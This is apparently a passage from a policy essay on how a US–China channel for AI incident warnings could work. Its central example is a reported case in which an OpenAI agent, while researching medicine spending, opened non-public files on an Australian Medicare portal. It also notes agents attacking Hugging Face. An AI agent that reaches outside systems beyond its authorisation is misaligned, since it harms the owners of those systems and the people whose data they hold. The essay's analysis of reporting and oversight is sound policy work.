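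These details matter even between friendly countries. In 2026 an American company took almost three months to tell Australia about an incident, and Australian officials then needed twelve days to understand it.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The portal published statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

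The timeline below uses Australian dates, so it starts on 19 June. Most of it comes from government emails and messages tabled in parliament and set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The 15 September entry is from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and the 22 September entry is from National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

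| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency reports the case to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
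| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials, who now understand what the agent did | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. It found the incident only in a review of billions of agent runs, which it started after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It emailed its report to an address for tip-offs from the public, where the email sat for 35 and a half hours. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". But the email had offered a technical briefing, so the Australian government was at least partly responsible for the last twelve days.

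A similar case between the United States and China would involve another step. The company would have to tell its own government, which would then have to decide whether to tell the other one.

### Which events trigger a warning

Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed about where to set the threshold. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. The Medicare case would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

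A threshold based on harm would limit the number of calls, so officials would take each one seriously. But the warning might come only after the damage, when the victim's government is already looking for someone to blame. A threshold based on the act would allow earlier warnings, but agents now visit so many websites that trivial reports could overwhelm the line.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice with nuclear accidents. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, neither side had to finish an investigation before calling.

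Before the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement listed particular acts to avoid, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, so a captain could follow the rules without having to judge what counted as "dangerous".

An AI channel could combine the two approaches. Unauthorised access to a short list of systems (power, hospitals, banks, government networks and anything military) would always trigger a warning, while incidents elsewhere would trigger one only if they caused serious harm. The list would cover the Medicare portal.

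Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. Governments are very unlikely to report their own attacks, but they could use the channel to warn about criminals or terrorists who have obtained a dangerous model.

Some errors would remain outside any likely definition. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarises an article in the American magazine The National Interest about an AI-assisted intelligence report of 26 September. The report is said to have wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces reportedly prepared to intercept it before senior officials discovered the mistake. The account is second-hand and unconfirmed. If true, this was the kind of error most likely to cause a clash, but reporting it would have revealed what American intelligence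 was watching.

Governments should also be able to use the line to ask questions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions that growing technology outages in the United States led President Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. A government that hasn't yet found the cause of such outages may want to ask whether the other side knows anything about them.

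### How a government learns of an incident from its companies

Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about.

The simplest option is to rely on companies to volunteer the information. This requires no new law, and OpenAI eventually told Australia without being forced to. But a company that volunteers chooses when to report and whom to tell.

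A legal duty to report would give the government more control over both. California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. But California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare case. Both are state laws, and neither requires officials to tell a foreign government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule is aimed mainly at operators whose own networks are affected. It doesn't clearly cover a developer whose agent enters someone else's network abroad.

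If the deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery, a company can avoid reporting by not looking. The rules therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting. The developer would have to keep records of what its agents do on outside systems and review them at fixed intervals.

Punishment is the other difficulty. According to National Herald, the Australian inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. This is understandable, but it could make the next company's lawyers want to delay a report. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system have usually been able to avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. As a similar compromise, AI developers could get protection for fast reports and lose it if they conceal an incident.

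### Who staffs the line

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because communication had been slow during the Cuban missile crisis, when one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The hotline connected teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty remark or a bad translation. The American operators worked around the clock in the Pentagon.

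The line proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken them for the start of an American intervention. An AI channel would have much the same purpose.

The hotline could rely on generalists because its messages were mostly about what leaders intended. A warning about an AI agent also has to explain what the software did and whether it has stopped. There are four plausible places to put the desk:

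- **The leaders' offices** can make decisions at once, but they would be a poor place to handle a technical report at three in the morning.
- **The trade teams** under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng already know each other, but they might be tempted to use a warning in a dispute over tariffs.
- **The armed forces** have duty officers at all hours. However, a civilian accident could look more threatening if a general reported it, and China has suspended military contacts before.
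- **A technical body**, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or a national cyber security centre, would understand the incident best, but it may lack the authority to speak for the government.

Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The researchers in The National Interest want the channel to include military officers and technical experts as well as diplomats, according to an Arabic summary of their article on HeadTopics. Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

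A technical desk with authority to send a first notice seems the best choice, provided it also has written rules for when to wake a minister or the president. If the desk needed political approval every time, one slow official could delay the warning.

### What to say and what to keep secret

A warning can reveal what the sender's best model can do, how well a company supervises its agents, or where the victim's network is weak. Each government will suspect the other of collecting this information for its own use. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts through tense periods depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. According to EconoTimes, Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

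The rules for reporting nuclear accidents again offer a model. Under a 1986 convention negotiated after Chernobyl, a country whose accident could affect other countries must promptly tell them what happened, when and where. It must then send further information to help them limit the consequences, but it doesn't have to share its reactor's design.

A first notice about an AI incident could similarly answer six questions:

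- When did it start?
- Which outside systems did the model or agent reach?
- Is it still running?
- Who operates it?
- What should the receiver do to protect itself?
- When will the next message come?

The sender could keep back the model's weights, training methods and test results, but it would have to identify any weakness in the receiver's systems so that the receiver could repair it. Both sides should agree not to publish that part of the notice until the repair is finished.

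A notice with very little content is easier to agree on and safer to send. But a receiver told only that "an incident has occurred" may become more alarmed without being better able to protect itself.

### How soon

Bessent has said the two governments want a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and EconoTimes describes him as expecting prompt notice. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so there is a case for sending a warning as soon as anyone suspects a problem. But early reports are often wrong, and a government that has raised several false alarms may hesitate to raise another.

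Sending the alert before the explanation would ease this trade-off. The sender could issue a short notice within hours, marked as unconfirmed, followed by a fuller account within three days and a final report after a month. A mistaken notice would then do little harm, because the sender could withdraw it in the fuller account.

The Medicare dates show how much time different rules would have saved. The time limits in the table are illustrative and don't come from any existing agreement.

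| Stage | Actual delay | Rule that would have shortened it | Delay under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Developers check their agents' activity on outside systems every week | At most 7 days |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | Developers report within 72 hours of discovery | 3 days |
| From the email to a reader | 35.5 hours | Notices go to a staffed desk, which acknowledges them within an hour | 1 hour |
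| From the reader to the cyber security centre | About 4 days | The desk is part of the centre | None |
| From the centre to a clear understanding | 7 days | The developer briefs officials within 48 hours of its notice | 2 days |

Together, these rules would have cut the total delay from 95 days to about 12. The 72-hour deadline alone would have saved only 26 days and left a delay of 69, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the incident for most of that time. The weekly check would have saved the most, 47 days, if it had caught the incident. But OpenAI had to search billions of runs, and an automatic check could easily have missed this one.

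In this case, a staffed desk would have saved only about a day, though its staff could also have told the prime minister's office on the first day instead of the ninth. The desk would matter much more in a crisis, such as an agent moving through a power company's network, where the whole emergency could last less than 35 hours.

### What the receiver must do

The receiver's minimum duty is to acknowledge the message, so that the sender knows a person has read it. The receiver could also promise to check its own systems and report what it finds. A more ambitious rule would require the receiver to consult the sender before retaliating.

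Governments are unlikely to accept that last rule in a strong form, because it would let an attacker gain time by calling its attack an accident. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents reached sensitive infrastructure, he saw no clear way for either government to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

A sender can't prove its intentions, but it can offer facts that the receiver can check. For example, it could list the network addresses the agent used, the times of each connection, and when the company shut the agent down. The receiver could compare the list with its own records. If they match and the activity stops when the sender said it would, an accident becomes a more plausible explanation. If the activity continues, the receiver has good reason to distrust the message.

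This would not rule out a carefully staged deception, but it should help with the more common danger, where a government sees a break-in from abroad and has no other explanation for it. At a minimum, the receiver could reasonably promise to acknowledge the message within an hour, check the facts it has been given, and reply within a day. It would remain free to defend its networks in the meantime.

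### How to test the line

American and Soviet operators tested the 1963 hotline every hour, taking turns to send harmless text. The tests showed that the equipment worked and that an operator was alert at the other end. They also made messages routine, so using the line didn't in itself signal a crisis.

Crisis lines between the United States and China have a worse record. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created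 the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Beijing and Washington disagreed in 2023 about what the line was for, and better equipment wouldn't have helped. Beijing saw a call as something to grant or withhold depending on the state of the relationship, whereas Washington wanted the line for times when relations were bad. An AI channel will have the same problem unless both sides agree that answering it is routine and concedes nothing. It would be easier for a technical desk that exchanges a test message every day to treat calls as routine than for a minister who has to decide whether to take one.

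Daily tests only show that the desks are staffed. Staff also need exercises in which they decide whether an event meets the threshold, what to disclose and whom to wake. In one scenario, a fictional AI agent from one country might disrupt a port in the other. Each government could run the scenario separately and compare only the timings, which would reveal less to the other side than a joint exercise.

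### What to publish

The two governments could keep everything about the channel secret, which would make it easier to admit mistakes. Publishing every warning would put companies under the most pressure to improve, but it would discourage reports and could expose weaknesses before anyone fixed them. The Australian messages show a milder version of this tension, since government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready to, according to Information Age.

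Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met about once a year to review the previous year's incidents, and they kept most of the discussion private. The meetings continued even when relations were very bad, including in the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Serious incidents became less frequent, although they didn't stop. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet waters. The agreement worked best against recklessness and could do little when a government caused an incident on purpose to make a political point.

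The closest US–China equivalent is a series of military maritime talks that began under a 1998 agreement. The latest round took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapping with the meeting between Trump and Xi. Officers reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on an agenda for a 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The article gives no count of incidents and no example of either side breaking a rule, so it doesn't show whether encounters are getting safer.

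An AI channel could publish a little more without much risk. Yearly figures for tests, warnings and average response times would reveal no secrets about any model, and they would let outsiders see whether anyone was using the channel.

### What unofficial talks had prepared

Officials designing the channel can build on Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts and former officials), which have worked on related problems for years. One of the longest-running began in 2019 between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) describes it from the Chinese side. The group met twice a year, even when official relations were at their lowest, and worked through hypothetical cases such as the use of large models to support battlefield decisions. It agreed on 25 terms but couldn't agree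 on how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence".

That gap would matter on an incident line, because one of the first things a receiver would ask is whether an agent acted autonomously or followed an instruction.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, have focused on catastrophic risks. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. In Venice that September, they called on governments to create authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and to prepare jointly for emergencies. The red lines could serve as a first draft of the trigger list, and the Venice proposal covers much of what Triolo thinks both countries need domestically.

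It is hard to tell how much of this officials used. The Brookings–Tsinghua group invited official observers and sent summary reports to both governments, so they at least had access to its work. In a commentary published before the first official talks in Geneva, Brookings proposed that the United States and China agree that only humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same point in Lima in November 2024. This is the best candidate for an idea that moved from experts to leaders, but the United States had adopted the policy before the commentary appeared, so the experts may have influenced the timing more than the content.

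In May 2026 Xiao Qian, one of the two Tsinghua scholars, recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents, scenario exercises and work on shared terms, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed incident reporting and early warning, on condition that the exchange was mutual and the United States didn't define the rules alone. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI among the proposals experts made shortly before the September summit.

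The leaders then agreed on a channel, but the public texts so far lack the exercises, shared terms and definition of an incident that would make it usable. Officials may be using the experts' definitions in private, but neither government has said so.

### Signs that the channel exists

There was still no clear report of the line in operation in early December 2026. Outsiders will probably never see the messages themselves, but they can look for these signs:

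- Each government names the office that runs its end of the line. Naming the minister in charge of the wider dialogue isn't enough.
- Both publish the same description of a reportable incident, in English and Chinese.
- Each has a rule that requires its AI developers to report such incidents by a deadline.
- Both confirm that they have exchanged a test message, and give the date.
- Staff from the two desks hold an exercise, jointly or in parallel.
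- A yearly notice gives the number of tests and warnings.
- After a publicly known incident, both governments confirm that one warned the other.
- The desks keep answering during a serious dispute over Taiwan, chips or tariffs.
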